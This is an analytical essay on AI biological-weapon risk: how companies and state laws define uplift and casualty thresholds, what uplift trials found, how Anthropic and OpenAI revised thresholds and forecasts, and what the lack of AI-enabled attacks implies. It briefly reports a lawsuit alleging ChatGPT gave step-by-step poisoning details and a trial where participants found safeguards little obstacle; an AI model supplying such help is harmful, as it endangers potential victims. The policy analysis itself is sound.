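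In the list of company thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum compiled in May 2025, Microsoft classed someone with a science or engineering education as "medium-skilled", between a "low-skilled" person and someone with a relevant PhD. It counted meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled person working on a known weapon as High risk, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person as Critical. Amazon's threshold referred to a "non-subject matter expert", which could include a physics professor.

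Suppose a model lets people with biology degrees make a known agent but is useless to anyone who has never studied science. OpenAI would say it helps novices, while Microsoft would say it helps people of medium skill. Both descriptions would be correct, but a reader who saw only the word "novice" might greatly overestimate the danger. If 1,000 people wanted to carry out an attack and 30 had biology degrees, this model would help those 30, while a model that could coach complete beginners might help all 1,000.

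Expertise is hard to rank on a single scale because training in one field does not make someone skilled in another. The ten people in the Los Alamos trial had never worked in a wet lab, so they were novices at the task, but they were also employees of a national research laboratory. A claim about novices is much clearer if it states both their level of education and their laboratory experience.

### What counts as help

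OpenAI's High threshold requires help that enables a novice to create a threat, whereas CB-1 requires only significant help. Suppose a chemistry graduate could create a threat in twelve months with textbooks and a search engine, or in six with a model. Most people would call that significant help, so it counts towards CB-1. It arguably doesn't count towards High, because the graduate could have done it without the model.

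"Meaningful" is vague, but OpenAI gives examples. A model in its lowest tier, which offers at most "minor uplift", may provide step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshoot common failures. To reach the next tier, which matches High, the model's information should resemble a conversation with an expert, be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and lead to "accurate and successful troubleshooting". By OpenAI's standard, then, a journalist who gets a chatbot to print detailed instructions has not shown that it reaches High.

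Anthropic doesn't always decide whether a model gives significant help. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that once its safeguards are strong enough, it may say less about whether a model crosses a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall risk assessment. The test results for Opus 4.8 would not have settled the question. The model scored 0.77 on one long virology planning task and 0.89 on another, and Anthropic calls a score above 0.80 "notable" on both. On SecureBio's troubleshooting test, the model scored 0.47, about twice the experts' average.

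Anthropic applied its CB-1 safeguards to Opus 4.8 and later treated Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Outsiders can learn from these decisions which safeguards the models have, but not how large an uplift Anthropic considers significant.

The wording of CB-2 matters even more, because a change to it can change whether an existing model meets the threshold. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and deploy weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. It now covers models that can replace world-leading specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds, in making weapons about as damaging as Covid-19 or worse. Suppose a model halves the time such a team needs to make and deploy a weapon, but still makes mistakes that only a leading specialist would catch.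 On a plain reading, the model meets the old threshold if the weapon is far more damaging than Covid-19, but it doesn't meet the new one.

Anthropic called the change a clarification and said that its reasons for clearing earlier models would still apply. That is partly fair, since it had cleared Claude Mythos Preview because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment, abilities one would want from a leading specialist. But the new wording does more than clarify, because it also sets a higher bar for help and a lower one for harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called replacing specialists a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that route.

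Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 might save even experts substantial time, and that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report concluded that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet its new threshold for novel weapons. Both parts of that conclusion can be true, but quoting only the first would leave a very different impression from quoting only the second.

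Replacing a specialist is also hard to measure. In one test that Anthropic uses, a model must predict how well RNA sequences will perform a function and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the test, has given it to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th-percentile human score at prediction but did not reach the 75th percentile at design, so whether it matches a top specialist depends on how much each half counts. Such comparisons also depend on the resources allowed. MCNAIR estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as much to work with as Claude Mythos 5.1 did, and suggested giving the model more computing time.

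The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of words. Suppose 30% of biology graduates complete a harmless test task with a new model, while 10% would have completed it with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best AI models of 2023, and 25% with everything else now available to the public, including older models. The new model triples the success rate by OpenAI's 2021 baseline and doubles it by the 2023 baseline in CB-2. Amazon's 2025 threshold uses other publicly available research or tools as its baseline, and by that measure the model raises the rate by a fifth. A company that treated a doubling as significant would count the increase as significant under the first two baselines but not the third.

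### How many people have to be hurt

The casualty thresholds differ far more than the definitions of help. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for catastrophic risk at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's main safety policy sets the line for "severe harm" much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. CB-2 uses Covid-19 as its measure, and the estimates Anthropic cites for that pandemic start at 7 million excess deaths, about 140,000 times the 50-person threshold in the state laws.

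The table applies these lines to three imaginary attacks. It assumes that the toxin attack does less than $1 billion in damage.

| Casualty line | A toxin kills 10 people and seriously injures 60 | An outbreak kills 3,000 people | A pandemic kills 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Over | Over | Over |
| OpenAI's figure for legal compliance: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident | Under | Over | Over |
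| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Under | Over | Over |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Under | Under | Over |

The second row comes from the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the new laws. Its figure counts only deaths, although the state laws also count serious injuries. OpenAI gives the figure as one example of the severe harms the framework covers, so it may not have intended a narrower test.

Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't fit in the table because it contains no number. In May 2025 it referred to a "mass casualty event", according to the Frontier Model Forum. The current wording refers to harm on a "severe scale", which is no easier to apply. Most people would probably call 70 casualties from one attack mass casualties, but fewer would call that harm on a severe scale.

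The threshold for mass casualties also determines which technologies look dangerous. The National Academies committee found in 2025 that biological design tools could already design toxins, and that any resulting threat would probably be local. A local attack could easily injure more than 50 people, so these tools matter under the threshold in the state laws. They matter much less to someone worried about another Covid-19, because toxins don't spread from person to person. A sceptic who says that design tools pose no catastrophic risk and a California official who says that they might could therefore both be right, because they define catastrophe differently.

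Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in both senses. Anthropic (2026) recommended that federal legislation define it as SB 53 does. In its own policy, the company uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. It has a good reason for this, since a policy about the worst outcomes needs a higher threshold than a law about reporting and prevention. But Anthropic was reporting under its own policy when it described the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" with Opus 4.8's safeguards in place. Readers who knew only the legal definition might take that as reassurance about an attack with 60 victims. A model could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that size and a 1 in 10 million chance of contributing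 to a pandemic, and "very low" might describe only the pandemic risk.

The laws and the companies also require different causal links. Under the laws, a model may contribute materially to an attack that would have succeeded without it. If an attacker used a chatbot for months but would have managed with textbooks, a court might still find a material contribution, even though the model would not have provided counterfactual assistance under OpenAI's definition of High.

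### What the trials measured

Researchers have tried to measure uplift in at least half a dozen trials that compared people using a model with people using only the internet. The headline results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers tested different people on different tasks.

OpenAI published one of the first uplift trials in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Participants answered questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon, and experts graded the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence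 that experts benefit more. It does not support the common assumption that novices benefit most.

RAND published its planning exercise the same month. Its 45 participants worked in teams of three, most of which combined people with different kinds of experience, so it was not a trial of novices. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks planning an attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. The exercise measured only the quality of the plans, and the experts who rated them found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable the plans were.

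Two trials from 2026 did test novices, and they appear to contradict each other.

| | Active Site | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted as a novice | People with little or no laboratory experience; 153 took part | People with little training in biology |
| Baseline | The internet | The internet |
| What they did | Harmless tasks in a physical laboratory | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer |
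| Main measure | Completing the core sequence of tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Result with a model | 5.2% completed it | About four times as accurate as the internet group |
| Result with the internet alone | 6.6% completed it | The comparison group |

Only nine people in Active Site's trial completed the core sequence, so the results for individual tasks give a fuller picture. The group with a model did better on four of the five tasks, and on one of them 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a model might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

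Zhang and colleagues gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest problems. They estimated that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), which is strong evidence of a large effect on this kind of work. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty in getting information that could be misused.

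Both results can easily be right, because a model can do much of a computer task but can't do physical lab work. Someone who takes "meaningful help" to mean better answers can cite Zhang and colleagues, while someone who takes it to mean finished laboratory work can cite Active Site. OpenAI's definition of High requires that the novice be able to create the threat, so Active Site's trial came closer to testing that definition, though only for models from mid-2025.

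The value of a 4.16-fold gain depends on the starting score. It would raise novices who answer 5% of questions correctly with the internet to only 21%, but those who answer 20% correctly to 83%.

Anthropic's trials show how much can depend on a cut-off. For the Claude Opus 4 trial, the company listed a threshold ratio of 2.8. It later ran what the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 calls an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial". This trial addressed Anthropic's upper threshold, which then concerned state programmes with expert teams, so it didn't test whether novices could make a weapon. Groups with Anthropic's models scored 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as the internet group on written virology work, both below the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had chosen as the warning sign.

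A ratio of 1.97 is just below 2. If the internet group had averaged 30 points out of 100, the better of the two groups with a model would have averaged 59.1, and 60 would have reached the warning sign. A slightly stricter grader could have changed the result. The earlier trial also used a different limit, 2.8. Opus 4 scored 2.53 in that trial, which was under the limit but would have been well over a limit of 2. Anthropic may have had good reasons to use different limits for different tasks and actors, but someone who hears only that a model "stayed below the threshold for significant uplift" can't tell whether the limit was 2 or 2.8.

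None of these trials used the baseline in OpenAI's definition. Their comparison groups searched the internet of the time, which included material published after 2021 and, unless the organisers blocked it, text written by AI. If that material helped those groups, the trials underestimated uplift over the tools of 2021. Researchers could get closer to OpenAI's baseline by giving the comparison group a 2021 archive of the web and no AI tools.

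## Whether the claims and their dates have shifted since 2023

Claims about AI and biological weapons vary between companies and change over time. Some people who gave warnings in 2023 said what they expected by 2026, so readers can now compare those forecasts with what happened. Many of them have since revised their claims, as have some sceptics, which can be a sensible response to evidence or a way to avoid being judged wrong.

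Three questions help to distinguish an honest update from moving the goalposts. Did the person say whether the old claim came true before replacing it? Did they explain the change? Is the new claim easier or harder to refute? Suppose Nadia predicts in January that the river will flood the town by the end of June, and it doesn't. If she says that she overestimated the snowmelt, and now predicts a flood by December should more than 200 millimetres of rain fall in any week, she is updating honestly. If she says only that the town "remains at serious risk of flooding", she has moved the goalposts, even if the town really is at risk. Real cases are usually more mixed. There can also be a good reason to make a claim harder to refute, such as discovering that the old version relied on a measurement that meant very little.

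### Amodei's 2023 forecast

The best-known dated warning came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. Amodei (2023) said in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that certain steps in causing biological harm required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts and found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the systems expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the rest, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

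Amodei's oral statement gave the same extrapolation as his written testimony but did not mention guardrails, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He added that many more people would be able to carry out large-scale attacks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, had already gone further when he opened the hearing, saying that a number of the witnesses had put the timeline at two years "before we see some of the biological, most severe dangers", and that it might be shorter. Amodei's written version is the fairest one to score because it is the most careful and he chose the words himself.

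Amodei based the date on growth rates. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.7-fold to 20-fold growth a year, or roughly 180-fold to 8,000-fold over three years. But he did not say how powerful a model had to be to fill in the missing steps, so the calculation supports a forecast of rapid progress much better than it supports a date.

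The period he named ran from July 2025 to July 2026. His general forecast, that AI would become much better at science and engineering, has held up very well. He was also largely right about written knowledge, since a model was outscoring most expert virologists at troubleshooting by spring 2025. It is much less clear whether models can fill in all the missing steps. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model gives significant uplift in making known weapons, and a model that filled in every missing step would be giving more help than that.

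The condition about guardrails is less of an obstacle to scoring the forecast than it seems. One could argue that the forecast never applied, because Anthropic, OpenAI and some other companies did add guardrails. But guardrails limit what a model tells its users, not what it can do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company checks what its models can do by also testing versions without safeguards.

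Amodei described the missing steps only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. That was responsible, but it means outsiders can't check which steps AI models can now fill in. Anthropic could repeat its 2023 study with a current model and publish only the number of steps the model filled in, such as nine out of twelve.

The word "substantial" also makes the forecast hard to score. If Amodei meant a 20% chance, his Brier score would be 0.64 if models had gained the ability and 0.04 if they had not. If he meant 60%, the scores would be 0.16 and 0.36. So even a definite finding about the models would not show whether he had forecast well. The evidence so far suggests that he was right about the direction of progress and roughly right about when models would acquire written knowledge, but nobody has shown that he was right about the whole process.

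### What Amodei said in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that language models were approaching, or might already have reached, the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish. In the essay's section on biology, he reviewed what sceptics had said in 2023 but did not assess how accurate his own forecast from that year had been.

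Some of the new claims are easier to test. In 2023 he had spoken of a wider "range of actors", but he now specified someone with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who had not studied biology. His emphasis also shifted from models supplying facts that people could not look up to models coaching people through a difficult process over weeks or months, which he compared to a technical support line. Researchers can test the effect of coaching by watching people work in a laboratory.

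Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Active Site's laboratory trial tested models from the same period, and its 95% range for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling. The trial didn't test his claim directly, because the participants were novices doing harmless tasks. Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4 found more than a doubling, but only in the plans' grades, and a plan with a good grade can still have no chance of working. If Amodei was relying on this planning trial, he overstated what it had measured.

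Amodei's dates became vaguer. He saw "a serious risk of a major attack" over "a few years", and said he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became widely possible. Later in 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI had already created very real risks to computer security and that biological risks "may soon follow". That claim about biological risks is much harder to refute than his 2023 forecast, because it has no end date and he did not say what would count as the risk having arrived. He may still be right, but someone who had relied on his testimony could reasonably have expected him to explain what had become of the original forecast of two to three years.

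### How the companies' assessments changed

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both described the biological risk from their models as small. By the summer of 2025, they were adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give dangerous help with biological weapons. These are honest updates on the whole, since the models had improved and the companies published test results showing this.

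OpenAI also made a forecast that it could check soon afterward. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, quoted Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level. A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. OpenAI correctly forecast its own decision, but that is weak evidence of what the model could do.

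Two months before Heidecke's forecast, OpenAI had reduced its levels to two, High and Critical. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it wanted each level to correspond to specific commitments. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The change made it easier to see what OpenAI had promised, but it also removed the "medium" level, which had let outsiders follow a model's progress before it came close to High.

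OpenAI has no level in between, so it has relied on phrases. It called GPT-5 "on the cusp" of its High threshold in August 2025, and according to Transformer it used the same phrase about GPT-5.2 in December. Four months of progress may have made little difference, or OpenAI may have kept the wording anyway. A company could describe its models this way for years without anyone being able to show that it was wrong.

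Small changes in Anthropic's wording are similarly hard to interpret. It described the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.8, with its safeguards in place. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it called the risk "low but not negligible" and gave no reason for dropping "very". In the same summary, it did explain why it had raised a different estimate, about models behaving in unintended ways, from very low to low.

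### The promised definition of ASL-4

Companies have changed their thresholds as well as their assessments. Anthropic's changes are easy to follow because it has published several versions of its safety policy. In the first, from September 2023, it promised to define ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3, by the time its models reached ASL-3. They did so in May 2025, but nine months later Transformer reported that Anthropic had still not officially defined ASL-4.

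Anthropic had at least described the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, in a threshold it named CBRN-4. Its promise was meant to have those safeguards worked out in advance, so it applied even though none of Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, and the need was getting closer. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its case for placing Opus 4.6 below CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would like. It blamed its limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Anthropic missed its own deadline, though this is a believable reason for the delay.

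Later that month, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it said would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). It built the new text around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for external review, and moved its notes on the safety levels to an appendix.

### Commitments and tests in version 3

Before version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version abandoned many such commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

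The main reason given was that if one company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that the overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

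Anthropic warned that this change might happen and explained it openly. But the new policy is harder to hold the company to than a promise to pause. Outsiders could have caught Anthropic breaking that promise, but a company that falls short of a goal can say that it tried.

Tests specified in advance also became less important. The Opus 4.6 system card gives an example, though it concerns the ability to automate AI research rather than biological weapons. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily clear a model, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic then cleared the model mainly on the basis of staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic did score the original test and reported all this openly, but an outsider can check a benchmark score much more easily than employees' impressions.

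Version 3 of the policy doesn't restore such tests. Anthropic admits in the current text that it can't yet describe its evaluations in much detail in advance. Amodei argues against fixed lists of requirements because companies may end up devoting 95% of their compliance effort to things that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own policy. This is a persuasive reason to change the tests as models improve, but a much weaker reason not to announce the passing score for each new test before running it.

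Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks fits Amodei's argument badly. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category before one was set, although Anthropic continued to test for it. Within months of that change, Amodei was citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI had become strategically important.

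### The rewriting of CB-2

Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons had three different wordings in the first half of 2026.

| In force | Who the model helps | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 24, as CBRN-4 | State programmes with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons |
| From February 24, as CB-2 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | "Significantly help" them make and deploy weapons far more damaging than Covid-19 |
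| From May 26, as CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | "Functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading specialists in making weapons about as damaging as Covid-19 or worse |

These changes make it impossible to score one of Anthropic's forecasts. In February, Anthropic warned that clearing its models might "soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". By September it had cleared a much more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5. The forecast may have been right about the old threshold, but Anthropic was no longer using that threshold.

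Anthropic gave specific reasons for clearing Opus 5.5. Experts found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise didn't notice. These are good reasons to think that it can't replace a leading specialist, but they don't show that it would have stayed below the February threshold, which a model could cross just by giving significant help.

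The new wording therefore makes it harder to refute the claim that a model is below CB-2. Anthropic called the change a clarification and said its earlier clearances would still stand, but this is only a partial assessment of the old claim.

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader biological protections than it gives models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, including limits on research with both peaceful and harmful uses, even though it had concluded that neither model crossed CB-2. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid the burden of safeguards. The new threshold has made Anthropic's conclusions harder to check, but there is little sign so far that it has made the models less protected.

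### The evidence that sceptics ask for

Amodei accuses the sceptics of shifting their own claims. He says they argued in 2023 that Google already provided all the necessary information, and that when they could no longer defend that, they "retreated to the objection" that models could not help with the whole process of acquiring a weapon.

The first of these claims is now fairly easy to judge. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices did far better on biology problems with language models than with only the internet. The prediction that chatbots would never add much to a search engine was wrong.

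Sceptics had a better case if they were talking only about the models of 2023. Amodei writes that by the end of that year models were "clearly" providing information beyond what Google could for some steps. But trials published by OpenAI and RAND in January 2024 found no significant benefit on their main measures. Anthropic may have had better private evidence about particular steps, but sceptics could not have known that.

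It is also unclear how many sceptics retreated from their earlier claims. In 2023, 1a3orn was already asking whether a lack of information was the real obstacle, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued since 2012 that it was not the only one. Evidence about practical work therefore mattered to both from the start. Peppin and colleagues were at fault in a different way, because in 2025 they updated the evidence in their review but left its reassuring conclusion unchanged.

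Collectively, people on both sides have asked for more demanding tests over time. Transformer reports that as early as 2023 models were getting near-perfect scores on two of the most common tests, which were essentially multiple-choice quizzes. Attention then moved to practical knowledge, and later to laboratory trials. Each step made sense, because someone can know everything in a textbook and still be unable to measure out a tiny volume of liquid without contaminating it. People worried about the risk helped drive the change. SecureBio built the virology troubleshooting test, and AI companies have reportedly invested in their own laboratory trials.

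It is fair to ask for a laboratory trial, since both sides can see who finished the task. But trials are slow and expensive, so a sceptic who opposes every precaution until one has been run will often get results for models that are already out of date. Sceptics who want to avoid Amodei's accusation could say now what success rate, for which people and on which task, would change their minds.

### From novices to experts

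Novices in Active Site's trial did not get the large gains from using a model that some people had expected. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with a model would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without one. The actual figures were 5.2% with a model and 6.6% without.

Some people who worry about AI and biology responded that novices had been the wrong group to study. They argued that experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from each improvement in the models long before beginners do. The danger from experts would then have been growing for years by the time a novice succeeds. They also noted that some of the best-known attackers were highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

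Amodei uses the same two cases to support almost the opposite argument. He thinks few people have both the skill and the motive to release a plague, because anyone with the skill probably has a promising career and a lot to lose. He worries that AI will give that skill to the much larger number of people who have the motive but not the training. If models help experts a great deal and novices very little, there could still be a serious danger, but not the one he emphasised.

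Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths and will try once. A country of 100 million people contains 100 such people, while its 100,000 biologists include an average of 0.1. If a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a biologist has a 1 in 10 chance, each group produces an expected 0.01 successful attacks. A model that doubled either group's success rate would add the same amount of danger. Nobody knows the real figures, so it would be a mistake to ignore either group. A study that finds no effect on novices doesn't show whether models help experts.

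Many people were already concerned about AI helping experts before Active Site published its trial. OpenAI's 2024 trial included biologists with PhDs, and Anthropic was already testing whether AI could help expert teams. But someone who had warned mainly about novices can honestly shift their emphasis to experts only if they say that Active Site's trial lowered their estimate of the risk from novices, even if only a little.

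A trial could also test the new claim that models give experts a large benefit. Experts differ so much in experience that two groups are hard to compare, so each expert could do two similar harmless tasks, one with a model and one without. Half would use the model first, so that practice on the first task did not favour either condition. Before the trial starts, those who expect a large benefit should say how small a gain would prove them wrong. Otherwise, they could respond to another null result by saying that the real danger had always come from governments.

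## What the absence of an AI-enabled attack shows

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that AI was decisive in a biological attack, or even in a serious plot. Sceptics can fairly point to this, but how much it counts against a warning depends on how likely an attack was according to the warning.

### Attacks and plots up to December 2026

In early 2026 Transformer reported that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened yet, and none has become publicly known since. The closest case is an alleged plot in India, where police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men in November 2025. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reported that India's National Investigation Agency had charged all three with conspiring to poison people in public places with a non-transmissible toxin, under the guidance of handlers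 linked to Islamic State.

The evidence that AI was involved is second-hand. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites an assessment by Indago Technologies, a private firm, that the doctor used search engines and at least one public chatbot to research materials and suppliers. Neither News On AIR's report of the charges nor the police account in ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* mentions AI. Police caught the doctor after a confidential tip-off, before he had finished making the toxin. An official told ThePrint that the process "seemed to be perfect", but that investigators did not yet know how pure the product was or how the men meant to use it.

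Even if the assessment is right, the case is weak evidence of uplift. The doctor had a medical degree, a search engine and a foreign handler, so the chatbot may have saved him a lot of time or none. Like the imaginary arrest in the story of Ruth and Omar, the case fits a vague prediction but does nothing to confirm that novices will cause pandemics.

In other cases the connection is weaker still. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026 to sending threats to officials. Nearly 50 of his letters contained a white powder that he passed off as poison (The Washington Times, 2026). Hoodline (2026) reported that he had discussed the threats with a chatbot and asked what sentence he might face, but nothing suggests that using AI made him more dangerous. In November, Hot 101.9's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) described a lawsuit in which a Charlotte man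 claims that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details. That claim is unproven and concerns one intended victim. The five research cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 don't belong on the list, because the company did not assert that the scientists intended harm.

Attacks and plots of this kind were rare long before chatbots. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured 50, though the weapon was chemical. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and, according to Transformer, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Of the two, only the Tokyo attack would exceed the casualty threshold in California's law.

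Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s involving the same toxin as the Indian case. None caused mass casualties, because the preparations were generally crude. This record is only partly reassuring, because if each of 40 plots had a 7% chance of causing mass casualties, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did.

### How much three quiet years can tell us

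If the chance of an attack is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing this chance under one view by the chance under another gives the likelihood ratio, which is the number by which the evidence should multiply the odds of the first view against the second.

Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, figures that come from a 2025 survey of experts. The chance of three years without such an attack is 99.1% on the first estimate and 95.6% on the second, a ratio of only 1.04. After those three years, someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally plausible should give the higher one a 49.1% chance of being right instead of 50%. The table compares several claims with the 0.3% estimate.

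| Claimed yearly chance of an attack | Chance of three quiet years | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 10 to 1 against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 95.6% | About 190 |
| 5% | 85.7% | About 48 |
| 20% | 51.2% | About 10 |
| 50% | 12.5% | About 3 |

So the absence of an AI-enabled attack already counts heavily against an annual chance of 50%, since it was nearly eight times as likely if the chance was 0.3%. It barely counts against a chance of 1.5%, even though that would be five times as great a danger as 0.3%.

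Most warnings are closer to the top of the table than the bottom, or can't be placed in it at all. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would surely be meaningful, and the years without an attack are almost no evidence against it. They would also be weak evidence against Amodei's warning of a "serious risk of a major attack" over "a few years". If he meant a 20% chance over three years, there would still be an 80% chance of no attack in that time.

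*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a bolder forecast, from a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, or about 13% a year. On a broad reading, such an attack happened, because insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, although no terrorist caused a catastrophe with such a weapon in those years. Even if there had been no attack at all, that outcome would have been only about twice as likely under the view that such attacks were nearly impossible as under the experts' forecast.

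### Few attackers, slow projects and hidden cases

An ability can spread widely without anyone using it to attack. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer, but most people with the skill do not want to kill strangers.

Righetti built this into a model of one danger, that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. In the main scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees make a virus in a laboratory and helps them plan the attack. Without further protections, the number of people able to carry out such a project rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

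Righetti assumed that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. The central estimates therefore imply roughly one serious attempt every 130 years without AI and one every 20 years with it. At the higher rate, the chance of no attempt in three years is 86%, even after AI has made ten times as many people capable of one. These numbers depend heavily on judgement, particularly about how many people would try. But they show why someone can believe that AI has greatly increased the danger and still expect a decade without an attempt.

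An attack would also take time to prepare. If a model released in mid-2025 was the first to give attackers real help, and a project using it takes two years, the earliest attack would come in mid-2027. The absence of an attack before then would be no evidence about the model. Models may also still lack some of the relevant abilities. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from start to finish.

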